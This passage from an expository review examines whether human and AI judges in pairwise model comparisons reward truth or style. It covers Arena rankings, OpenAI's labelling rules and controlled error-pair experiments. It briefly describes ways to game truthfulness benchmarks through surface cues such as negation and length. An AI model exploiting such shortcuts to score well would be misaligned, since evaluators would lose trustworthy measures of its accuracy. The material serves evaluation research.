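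The adjusted strengths also still reflect every quality the formula leaves out. Arena later added emoji and tone to the formula, using an AI model to classify tone, and the ranking shifted again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Some of this may reflect the prompts or the models rather than the tone. For instance, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suspects this is because some users ask the chatbot to make fun of them. But a calm, factual manner seems to have been a disadvantage, and correcting for length and formatting had not removed it.

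The formula also omits relevance and a model's willingness to answer. In Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, Nathan Lambert reviewed contests between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noticed that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. A term for lists can adjust for the lists, but the refusals would still lower Claude's adjusted strength, even though a refusal makes no false statement about the question. Li and colleagues suggest that analysts could add words associated with refusal as another feature, which would help with refusals but not with other features the formula omits.

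Finally, no adjustment can supply knowledge that the voters lacked. If they couldn't tell true answers from false ones, removing the effect of style leaves only their other preferences and chance. This may be why, when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for 13 features of presentation, the new ranking agreed no better with outside tests. Remeli and Hardt's AI judges could partly tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and adjusting their choices for the four features Li and colleagues used barely changed the ranking, because presentation had already mostly favoured the accurate models.

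### When the order can be trusted

A large gap in accuracy keeps the more accurate model ranked first, but only if the judge can recognise falsehoods. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions and a rival is wrong on 60%, with independent errors, but the rival writes better and wins 70% of the equal-truth pairs. The ideal judge from the earlier example, who always puts truth first, gives the accurate model 67% of her votes. In the two-factor formula, a judge with an α of 3, who would pick the true answer 95% of the time if the two were equally suitable, gives it 61%. A judge with an α of 1.25 gives it only 45%, so it ranks second despite being right more than twice as often. If the rival were wrong on only 20% of questions, like model Y earlier, even the ideal judge would rank the rival first.

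A ranking is fairly reliable when the models differ widely in accuracy, every model attempts the questions, and the answers are short enough for the judge to check. It is even more reliable if the more accurate models also write better, as they did in Remeli and Hardt's study.

When models have similar error rates, other qualities can affect their ranking much more. Levtsov and Ustalov show this without a human or AI judge. They compared nine programs that score comments for toxicity from 0 to 1, and a formula awarded each win to the program whose score was closer to the correct label. Some programs gave only 0 or 1, so they beat more cautious programs whenever both were right. The Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of −0.23 with accuracy. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removed the reward for confidence, and the correlation rose to 0.93. On a second dataset, about the sentiment of reviews,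 the correlation was already 0.90 without rounding, so how much the ranking is distorted depends on which programs are overconfident.

The leading models on Arena now have very similar scores. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first in the last full week of November with 1,527 points and Claude Opus 4.7 tenth with 1,501. Under the Elo formula, that 26-point lead means the first would beat the tenth about 54% of the time. The 64% win rate of very positive answers over neutral ones corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. If even a quarter of that advantage went uncorrected, it could move a model from tenth place almost to first.

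Gemini 4 Carbon also came first on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This gives some support for its top place, but agreement on one model is little evidence about the other nine. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), so the best model is still far from reliable.

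Differences in willingness to answer can change the order even with a perfect judge. Suppose a bold model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while a cautious one answers 50 of them, gets 40 right and replies "I don't know" to the rest. The bold model has given 40 false answers and the cautious one 10. Assume that the bold model does equally well on both halves, that errors are independent, and that the judge splits her votes evenly when both models attempt a question and are equally right or wrong. The cautious model's win rate then depends on the rule for "I don't know":

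| Rule for "I don't know" | Cautious model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Leave these pairs out | 60% |
| It loses to any attempt | 30% |
| It beats a wrong answer and loses to a right one | 50% |
| It beats a wrong answer and ties with a right one | 65% |

Only the last rule follows from a literal standard of truth, under which neither "I don't know" nor a right answer is false. A voter who just picks the better answer may use any of the other rules, and you can't tell which one she used by collecting more votes.

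## Can instructions or separate questions keep truth and suitability apart?

The people running a comparison can give judges a priority rule for weighing truth against suitability. They can also ask about each in a separate question, so that judges don't have to weigh one against the other.

### OpenAI's priority rule

When OpenAI developed InstructGPT, its 2022 family of instruction-following models, it told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data. In the final evaluations, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. A labeller following these instructions could therefore prefer a fluent answer with an error in it when labelling training data and reject the same answer in the evaluation, but the reward model learned only from the training choices.

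The evaluation rule had an exception. Labellers were to rank the more helpful output higher if all of these conditions held:

- It was much more helpful than the other.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task was not in a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two outputs were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, OpenAI told labellers to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user. If the task didn't make clear which one that was, labellers were to record a tie. For borderline cases, they were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question is close to asking which output is better.

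Suppose a user asks how to keep a basil plant alive. One output explains light, watering and pruning, but wrongly says that basil originally comes from Italy (it is native to the tropics of Africa and Asia). The other output is "Give it light and water." The exception applies, and the output with the false claim wins, because it is much more helpful, its error makes no difference to the plant, and the stakes are low.

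Suppose the user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. One output explains how to space the doses and warns that many cold remedies also contain the drug, but it wrongly gives the limit as 5 grams. The other output is just "4 grams". Medical advice is a high-stakes domain, so the short, true answer ranks higher, however useful the rest of the long one is.

The labeller followed the rule both times, but the false answer won one comparison and the true answer won the other. From the ranks alone, an analyst can't tell whether the labeller in the basil comparison noticed the error and applied the exception or simply thinks basil is Italian. The paracetamol result is just as ambiguous.

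The rule also leaves "much" and "slightly" undefined, so careful labellers can disagree about the same pair. A stricter rule avoids this problem. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) includes a prompt under which an AI judge must choose the more harmless response and consider helpfulness only if the two are equally harmless. If the prompt put truth first in the same way, a trivial slip would outweigh any difference in suitability, and the basil advice would lose because of one remark about Italy.

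Telling judges to put truth first does not help them recognise falsehoods. In the earlier example, even a judge who recognised every falsehood and always put truth first gave the more truthful model only 40% of her votes, because suitability decided the pairs in which both answers were equally true.

### One question or three

Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether judges do better when they assess accuracy separately. They took 40 general questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each. There were six versions, each about 100 words long and again about 50 words long:

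- a correct answer
- one with a minor factual error, such as a made-up name or a wrong number
- one with several minor errors
- one with several major errors, such as the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day against stress
- one with no factual errors but a few spelling mistakes, as if by an advanced learner of English
- one with no factual errors but many grammatical mistakes, as if by an intermediate learner

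GPT-4 didn't always make the requested errors, so the researchers checked every answer and edited some by hand. The twelve kinds of answer form 66 pairs, which came to 5,280 comparisons across 40 questions and both orders of presentation.

The crowd was 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons under the same instructions. "Expert" here means someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not a specialist in the subject of the question. GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 also judged the pairs.

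Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, treating each kind of answer as a player that starts at 1000. They then repeated this with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table shows the ratings for five of the 12 kinds of answer, with GPT-4 using a separate prompt for accuracy.

| Answer | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy | Experts, overall | Experts, accuracy | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy |
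|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1056 | 1162 | 1180 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 963 | 1029 | 1040 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Long, several minor errors | 1032 | 1036 | 1024 | 1044 | 1206 | 993 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 1030 | 892 | 963 | 861 | 794 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 955 | 832 | 787 | 710 | 746 |

On the overall question, the crowd gave long answers with major errors an Elo rating of 1025 and short correct ones 970, so the long false answer would win about 58% of the time. The experts reversed the order, rating the long false answers 892 and the short correct ones 1029, so the correct answer would win about 69% of the time.

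Asking the crowd about accuracy alone changed almost nothing. Short correct answers scored 963 and short answers with major errors scored 955, so the correct answer would win only 51% of the time. Long answers with major errors scored 1030, and all six kinds of long answer scored higher on accuracy than all six kinds of short answer.

The experts did better, but they rated short correct answers (1040) about the same as long ones that contained several minor errors (1044). Their accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings. Wu and Aji infer that experts prioritise accuracy when judging overall quality, but the experts' general impression could equally have shaped their answers to both questions.

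A separate question about accuracy helped GPT-4 the most. It rated long answers with several minor errors well above short correct ones on overall quality, but well below them on accuracy. In one overall judgement, GPT-4 wrote that an "Ollivander Method" for resolving conflicts at work seemed to come from Harry Potter, but still preferred the answer that recommended it. This is discounting, since GPT-4 had identified the problem. A question about accuracy alone leaves less room for discounting.

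### How much length and grammar affect accuracy ratings

Because the answers differ in known ways, the ratings also show how much other qualities influenced judgements of accuracy. The next table gives the number of points by which each change to the long correct answer lowered its accuracy rating.

| Judge | Half the length | Several major factual errors | Many grammatical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
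| Crowd | 93 | 26 | 41 |
| Experts | 140 | 217 | 104 |
| GPT-4, separate prompts | 42 | 406 | 182 |
| GPT-4, one prompt for all three qualities | 138 | 479 | 373 |

If judges considered only accuracy, only the middle column would contain large numbers. The crowd penalised halving the length more than three times as heavily as several major errors. The experts penalised the errors most, but they also took 104 points off answers whose only fault was bad grammar. Some of that penalty may be reasonable, because bad grammar can make it hard to tell what a sentence claims.

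When GPT-4 assessed all three qualities in one prompt instead of separate ones, the penalty for bad grammar doubled and the penalty for brevity tripled, even though it was instructed to judge each quality independently. It also rated a long answer with one minor error (1221) above a short correct one (1146), although it had ranked them correctly when the prompts were separate. Even with separate prompts, its judgements were not fully independent. On the question about language, it rated long answers with major factual errors 420 points below correct ones, though a made-up pastime like "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga, may also have made the text seem less coherent.

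The experts' figures are much less certain than the crowd's. Each kind of answer appeared about 33 times in the experts' 200 comparisons, and 880 times in the crowd's if the crowd judged everything. By a rough calculation, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 85 points for the experts and 17 for the crowd. The experts' preference for short correct answers over long ones with major errors could therefore be partly chance, and a difference like 1040 against 1044 is too small to mean much. The experts' ratings do fall steadily as the errors in the long answers get worse, which is more convincing than any one gap. The crowd's preference for length is far too large to be chance.

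The two AI judges date from 2023, and GPT-4 rated answers it had written itself. Its results show that separate prompts can help, but they don't show how a current model would behave.

### Newer AI judges

Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini. The models scored single texts, such as news summaries, on one quality at a time, and the researchers compared these scores with human ratings.

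To detect whether other qualities affected a judge's score, the researchers divided the texts into two groups. In the first, a text's human rating on the quality being judged was similar to its ratings on the others, as with a summary that is both accurate and fluent. In the second, the ratings differed, as with a fluent summary full of errors. A judge that confuses the qualities will do worse on the second group, so the researchers measured how much the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings differed between the two groups.

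Every model showed a statistically significant gap on at least some qualities. The researchers then tried two simple changes to the instructions, with these average gaps in correlation:

| Model | Separate prompts | Separate prompts, with an instruction to ignore other qualities | One prompt for all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.152 |
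| Qwen3 32B | 0.164 | 0.161 | 0.205 |

Telling the judge to ignore other qualities made practically no difference. Only Qwen did clearly worse with everything in one prompt, so the advantage Wu and Aji found for separate prompts doesn't hold for every model.

The gap was smaller when the task was narrower. When the judge assessed a whole summary for consistency with its source, the gap was between 0.12 and 0.22. A program called FactScore splits the summary into single claims and checks only whether the source supports each one. With the same three models, its gap was 0.05 to 0.06, which could be due to chance. A single claim has little style or structure that could influence the judge.

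Li and Chaturvedi used the human ratings as the correct answers, which assumes that the raters kept the qualities apart. In support, they report that the raters agreed with each other about equally well in both groups of texts. But raters would also agree if they shared a bias, such as judging clumsy summaries to be less accurate than they are.

### When people do keep the qualities apart

Other studies suggest that people's separate ratings often reflect one general impression. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes human evaluators who reduced a long list of criteria to a few intuitive judgements and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of AI-written feedback for students, found that people's ratings of several qualities rose and fell together, while an AI model's ratings were mostly unrelated to each other. A halo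 effect would produce the pattern in people's ratings, but good feedback may also be good in several ways at once.

A small study by Balepur, Huang and Chang (2023), *Text Fact Transfer*, shows that separate votes can differ sharply. The researchers compared programs that adapt a text to a new topic, for example by turning a description of one university into a description of another. The new text should keep the original style and get the new facts right. Two students compared 200 pairs of outputs and voted separately on style and factuality, with a tie allowed on each.

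In one set of pairs, the students rated 91% as ties on style but only 49% as ties on factuality. In another set, made up of very short texts, they preferred one program's style in 86% of pairs and the other's in 3%, but they rated 78% of the same pairs as ties on factuality and split the rest 13% to 9%. A strong halo effect would have carried the style preference over to factuality.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. The students had a correct version of the text and could use Google for anything it didn't settle. "Style" meant closeness to a given model text, not good writing, so a win on style gave them little reason to rate the facts more highly. Two judges is also a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that Wu and Aji's crowd did badly partly because checking was hard, not because people can't answer two questions separately.

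Some researchers tell judges to ignore truth altogether. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to programming requests on seven qualities, including clarity, tone and mental effort, and then gave an overall preference. They were told to judge which answer better served a particular kind of user, not which was correct. This is a reasonable way to study suitability, but without a separate vote on correctness, we can't check whether the judges managed to ignore errors they had noticed.

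### WebGPT's comparison form

OpenAI used a much more elaborate form for WebGPT, a 2021 model that searched the web and answered questions with references. As *WebGPT* (2021) describes it, the judge worked through these steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read one answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well supported it is and how relevant it is to the question.
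5. Do the same for the other answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, the usefulness of what they say, and coherence.
7. Choose the more useful answer overall.

Each comparison had five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better".

On the form, judges assess whether claims are supported, not whether they are true. A claim counts as supported if a reliable reference backs it or if it is common knowledge. OpenAI chose this standard because it thought independent research by judges would be difficult and subjective. A false claim can therefore count as supported if a normally reliable source made a mistake, and an obscure true claim counts as unsupported if it has no reference. However, judges can usually apply this standard using the material in front of them.

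OpenAI gave judges a separate priority list for the final choice. Unsupported information came first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then additional helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and finally irrelevant material. Judges were asked to follow this order only roughly and to use their best judgement, and irrelevance could rank higher in extreme cases. This rule is looser than the one for InstructGPT's evaluation, but the marks on individual claims make it easier to see how a judge applied it. A judge who marked two claims in the winning answer as unsupported evidently noticed them and chose the answer anyway.

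OpenAI's comparisons took about ten minutes each on average, so the 21,548 it collected represent roughly 3,600 hours of work. Wu and Aji's experts needed about two minutes per comparison. For most of its project, OpenAI required the whole form for only 10% of comparisons and just the final choice for the rest. It later made the questions about unsupported information and coherence compulsory for every comparison.

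OpenAI trained its reward model on the final choice alone, and merged "much better" with "better". It also tried having the model predict some of the other ratings, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy at predicting choices. That is a weak test of the extra ratings' value, because the aim was to predict which answer judges found more useful overall. The ratings might add little to that prediction and still be the best available record of which answers made unsupported claims.

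### The order of the questions and the choice of judges

The order of the questions probably matters. Hosking and colleagues suspected that marking errors primes people to give them more weight, so asking about accuracy before overall quality may make truth count for more in the overall vote. That helps if the aim is to find the more truthful model, but it distorts a measure of what ordinary users prefer, because they don't fill in an error checklist first.

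The reverse order has a different risk, because a judge who has already called one answer better may be reluctant to call the other more accurate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that whichever quality is most noticeable at the time may dominate a rating, and suggests randomising the order to estimate such effects. It also recommends asking people the same question again later, which seems worthwhile because its analysis of an existing set of human ratings found that identical content had received scores from one end of the scale to the other.

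The wording of the question can also matter, at least for AI judges. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that one model, Clef, often picked the same answer whether it was asked which of two was more helpful or which was less helpful. An evaluator could run the same check on people by asking some which answer is more truthful and others which is less truthful. If both groups tend to pick the same answer, their votes on that pair are weak evidence of which is more truthful.

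Evaluators can also give each question to different judges. A judge who assesses only accuracy doesn't have to choose a favourite, and evaluators can give her sources and more time without paying for the same help on questions of tone. But she still reads the whole answer, so a bad first impression can make it look false, as happened when Hosking and colleagues showed people answers to the wrong question. Analysts also can't compare a judge's view of accuracy with her overall choice if different people answer the two questions.

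The effect of training is less clear. Wu and Aji's experts attended two tutorials on the criteria and outperformed the crowd, but they also had more formal education, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tutorials. WebGPT's judges received a video and detailed instructions, and went through a paid trial period. They agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74%, counting half an agreement when only one person chose a tie. These figures measure agreement on a final choice about usefulness, and judges who learn to apply a rule consistently can still miss the same errors.

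### What the extra answers reveal

The clearest benefit of separate questions is a better record. Suppose a judge compares a fluent false answer with a curt true one, and says which is more accurate and which is better overall. An analyst who knows which answer is false can interpret her two votes together:

| More accurate | Better overall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | True answer | She noticed the error and gave it enough weight, or she likes curt answers |
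| True answer | False answer | She noticed the error and discounted it |
| Tie | False answer | She missed the error and chose on suitability |
| False answer | False answer | She missed the error, or inferred that the curt answer was false |
| False answer | True answer | She misjudged the facts but preferred the curt answer |

Suppose 100 people judge this pair and 60 prefer the false answer overall. With a single question, the analyst learns only that. If 20 of the 60 also say that the true answer is more accurate, then a third of the false answer's support comes from people who apparently noticed the error and preferred the answer anyway. The other 40 need help with the facts, and a priority rule would not help them.

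Separate questions are good for identifying discounting but much worse for distinguishing missing from inferring. Asking about accuracy removes the direct weight of suitability (β in the two-factor model) but not the halo effect (γ), and it doesn't help a judge recognise errors she would otherwise miss. Wu and Aji's crowd showed both limits, since its accuracy ratings followed length closely and major errors hardly at all.

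Asking judges to mark the false statement, much as WebGPT's form asks them to mark unsupported claims, would better show whether they find an answer false or only less suitable. A judge who merely dislikes a short answer will struggle to point to anything false in it. If she marks a true statement as false, the analyst at least knows which fact she got wrong.

Separate questions are useful only if researchers keep the responses. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), contains 10,461 pairs of answers. Two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each pair, voting separately on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. Researchers can therefore study how often people prefer an answer that they consider less truthful. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which trains reward models to reflect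 disagreement between people, uses only the overall votes from MultiPref and drops the ties. This suits its purpose, but a model trained on those votes gets no more information about truth than if the judges had answered a single question.

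## What can be learned from pairs that differ only in truth?

A judge who calls a fluent false answer more accurate than a curt true one may have missed the error or taken the curtness as a sign of falsehood. Researchers can find out which by writing pairs of answers that differ in only one known respect.

The judge sees two kinds of controlled pair, and for each pair she says which answer is more truthful or declares a tie. An error pair tests whether she detects falsehood. Both answers have the same style, but one contains an inserted falsehood, such as 1969 instead of 1959 for the first photographs of the far side of the Moon, so she should choose the true one. A presentation pair tests whether suitability affects her verdict on truth. Both answers state the same facts, but one is more polished or more confident, so she should declare a tie.

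A judge who misses an error can still pick the true answer by luck. If her guesses fall on both answers equally often, the false answers she picks show how many of her correct picks were lucky. Detection is then the share of error pairs in which she picks the true answer, minus the share in which she picks the false one. Leakage is the share of presentation pairs in which she picks the polished answer, minus the share in which she picks the plain one. Here are four invented judges:

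| Judge | Error pairs: true / false / tie | Detection | Presentation pairs: polished / plain / tie | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% / 10% / 10% | 70% | 12% / 10% / 78% | 2% |
| Ben | 35% / 25% / 40% | 10% | 12% / 10% / 78% | 2% |
| Cleo | 80% / 10% / 10% | 70% | 55% / 10% / 35% | 45% |
| Dev | 35% / 25% / 40% | 10% | 55% / 10% / 35% | 45% |

Cleo finds most errors, like Ana, but treats polish as evidence of truth when she finds none, so we can't distinguish the two using error pairs alone. Ben, like Ana, isn't swayed by polish, but he rarely notices an error, which presentation pairs alone wouldn't reveal. Giving Ben sources might help him, while Cleo might do better if she saw both answers in the same plain style.

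If the judge has to choose, the two-factor model gives similar information. Suppose she picks the true answer in 78% of error pairs, which makes α about 1.25, and the polished answer in 62% of presentation pairs. The log-odds of 62% are about 0.5, so polish affects her verdict 40% as much as truth does. When the polished answer is the false one, the log-odds of her picking the true answer should be 1.25 − 0.5 = 0.75, or a probability of about 68%. A researcher can test this prediction on pairs that differ in both truth and polish. If she does much worse, polish also makes errors harder for her to notice, as a confident tone may have done in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

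### Errors inserted by hand

Findeis and colleagues built 100 error pairs to test AI judges, and had people judge them too. They took questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, and had GPT-4o mini answer each one twice, in roughly five or eight sentences. They then changed one to three facts in one answer by hand, such as names, numbers or dates, and tried to keep its style the same. If they noticed an obvious error in the other answer, they corrected it.

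Three non-experts judged every pair. On average, 18% of their judgements were ties, and the rest agreed with the known label 76.83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of all judgements, then, about 63% were correct, 19% were wrong and 18% were ties, so by the subtraction above they detected the errors about 44% of the time.

This estimate is rough, partly because the two answers differed in more than the inserted errors. In a published example about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the altered answer gives the tower nine storeys and mentions possible sabotage. The other answer correctly gives it eight, but claims that the last bell was installed in 1377, although the largest bell dates from the 1650s. Both answers are false by a strict definition, and a judge who knew about the bells could reasonably declare a tie. Findeis and colleagues claim only that the altered answer is likely to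 be less accurate.

They also tested AI judges with and without the claim-by-claim search tool described earlier. A GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt to pick the better answer was right on 63% of pairs without the tool and 81% with it. Another GPT-4o judge, whose longer prompt told it to write its own answer before comparing the two, was right on 78% without the tool and 80% with it. The longer prompt therefore gave most of the improvement without any searching, and the two points gained by adding the tool to it amount to only about two of the 100 pairs.

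The AI judges with search scored higher than the human annotators. The annotators' score of 76.83% is inflated because they could avoid the hardest pairs by declaring a tie. If a tie counts as half right, their score falls to about 72%.

Search access alone was not enough. GPT-4o did not notably improve on any of four datasets when Findeis and colleagues gave it web search and a tool for running code, but no procedure for using them. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could also search, and they missed most of the errors in assertive answers. People may also need a procedure, such as checking one claim at a time, though neither study tested this.

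A fact-checking tool can also lead a judge to give truth too much weight. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 mistakes that their AI judge made on general chat tasks. In nine, it had used the wrong tool. For example, it sometimes checked the facts in two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate reply, when it should have chosen the refusal.

A judge that does well on ordinary pairs may still miss inserted errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on answers to questions about Korean culture. On ordinary pairs, where people had rated one answer clearly higher, GPT-4o agreed with the human ratings 88% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89%. But when people deliberately corrupted answers with false information, AI judges failed to detect and penalise it. The ordinary pairs probably contained many other clues to which answer was better.

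### When true and false answers look different

Two answers can differ in more than truth even when we know which one is correct. Findeis and colleagues also built pairs of computer programs, taking the correct ones from an existing collection and the incorrect ones from GPT-4. Without tools, AI judges picked the correct program only 26–42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured text like their own. One judge's score rose from 38% to 72% when it could use a tool that ran the code.

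TruthfulQA has a related problem. In its original multiple-choice version, a model had to find one true answer among several false ones. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. It uses two rules:

1. Rule out any option that implies another option, since only one can be correct. If one option is that Jesus turned water into wine and another is that water can become wine, the option about Jesus can't be the only correct one.
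2. Pick the odd one out. If five options describe different disasters that follow from staring at your reflection in a lake and one is "nothing happens", choose "nothing happens".

The tree applies whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guesses among those options. An implementation that used a language model to apply the rules reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version, which Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) describe in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question now has one true answer and one false answer that expresses the misconception. Where they could, the creators chose false answers similar in format and length to the true ones. They found that nearly all models scored higher with two options than with many, which suggests that models hadn't relied much on the old shortcuts.

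However, the new version also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on half of the pairs without showing it the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, used a much simpler program with no knowledge of the world. It correctly classified 68.9% of answers as true or false using only six features of their form, including length, hedging and use of negation.

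The 83% probably overstates the problem, because a language model can recognise some true answers, such as "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system", without seeing the question. The 68.9%, which can't come from such knowledge, comes mostly from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often appropriate when a question invites a misconception.

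Still, this difference would distort a measurement of human judges. Someone who knew none of the facts could pick the answer that opens with a negation, and guess when both or neither do. She would choose correctly about 60% of the time, and by the subtraction above she would appear to detect 19% of the falsehoods.

Namjoo and colleagues reduced the problem by repeatedly removing the pair that most helped their program, then restoring any pairs that did little harm. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the program was right on 52.2% of them. They also built 131 pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, more hedged or opened with a negation. A classifier based on the language model Llama 3.2 3B got 26.7% of these right after training on the full TruthfulQA, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned set. Pairs with reversed cues could test people in the same way, because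 a judge who relies on the cues will score below 50%.

Matching the answers on one feature can create a new shortcut. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined RewardBench, a test for AI judges. Its designers tried to keep the correct answer from being the longer one, and as a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, a similar test, instead presents every pair in three styles. A program that considered only surface form was right on 54.7% of RM-Bench pairs, which is closer to chance.

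### How people confirm what an edit changed

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied Arena's "both are bad" votes) combines both kinds of controlled pair. It has two measures:

S = P(the verdict stays the same, given an edit that preserves the meaning)

R = P(the verdict changes, given an edit that changes the meaning)

R corresponds roughly to detection, and 1 − S to leakage. A judge who gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one who changes her verdict after every edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both would average 0.5 without needing to read the texts, so Chen and colleagues report R and S separately.

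Some edits changed how much a scientific claim asserted. For example, "The method may improve performance in this basin" became a claim about all basins, or that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Other edits, such as reordering clauses, were supposed to leave the meaning unchanged.

To check whether the edits had worked, Chen and colleagues had three annotators independently read 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decide whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. They kept a pair only if most of the annotators' verdicts matched the intended effect. They also dropped every type of edit on which the annotators agreed with each other less than 75% of the time.

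The annotators confirmed 246 of the 288 edits that were supposed to change the meaning. Only 96 of the 190 edits that were supposed to preserve it survived:

| Edit intended to preserve the meaning | Agreement between annotators | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the format | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Changing the register | 98% | 54 of 55 |
| Reordering clauses | 97% | 22 of 23 |
| Padding | 69% | 0 of 59 |
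| Elaborating without widening the claim | 40% | 0 of 33 |

Both edits that failed made the sentence longer. The language model that wrote the padding used phrases like "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. In 67.4% of an early batch of 46 pairs, most annotators thought the edit had changed the sentence's claim. Telling the model to avoid such phrases did not work, but an automatic filter reduced the figure to 10.9%. Even then, one annotator often thought a more precise description changed the claim, while the other two almost never did.

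In any experiment on length, researchers who lengthen an answer without having people check the result may add claims as well as words. Judges may then react to the new content rather than the length.

Chen and colleagues used the confirmed pairs to test seven AI judges. A judge that changes its verdict easily will look sensitive, so they compared the judges at settings where each left at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after a harmless edit. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges missed about two-thirds of the meaningful changes. They detected 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "most", but only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge.

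The 0.319 is not a rate of error detection, because an exaggerated claim need not be false. Changing "may improve" to "improves" is also subtler than getting a date wrong. Most of the seven models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may do better. People set the correct labels but did not act as judges, so the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary human judge would miss a removed hedge.

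### When a tie is the right verdict

A judge can reduce leakage by declaring more ties, but may then also declare ties on error pairs. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied this trade-off in AI judges. They distinguish correct ties, where the answers have equivalent content, from reasonable ties, where the answers differ so slightly that people also tend to declare a tie. If people clearly see a difference, a tie loses a real distinction.

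Zhao and colleagues had two people check 200 pairs of answers that reached the same conclusion but displayed their sources differently. The annotators did not know which verdict the researchers expected. Besides deciding whether the answers were equally correct, they checked:

- whether the answer with more visible sources added any facts
- whether the answers differed in a name, number, date, yes-or-no verdict or final conclusion
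- whether the display of sources could make an answer more attractive without making it more correct

Both annotators called 183 of the 200 pairs equivalent. This check seems more thorough than asking only whether two texts mean the same thing, because a single changed date is easy to miss in an otherwise identical answer.

The annotators also read 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but one left out a step in the reasoning. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. In another 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific, and both annotators preferred it in only one.

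The AI judges strongly preferred answers with visible sources. In one set of pairs with identical content, GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Stricter prompts turned such preferences into ties, but some judges then also declared ties when one answer was missing a step. Under the second-strictest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the complete answer 71.5% of the time and declared a tie in the other 28.5%. Under the strictest, GPT-5.5 picked the complete answer only 2% of the time, partly because that prompt told judges to declare a tie if two correct answers differed only in presentation or in the detail of their reasoning.

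The strict prompts did much less harm when one answer was wrong. In those pairs, the judges still chose the correct answer at least 93% of the time.

Whether a tie loses information therefore depends on the question. If one answer explains every step and the other skips one, but neither makes a false statement, a tie correctly answers "Which is more truthful?" but not "Which is better?" The judges who declared ties under the strictest prompt judged the truth of the conclusions well but overall quality poorly.

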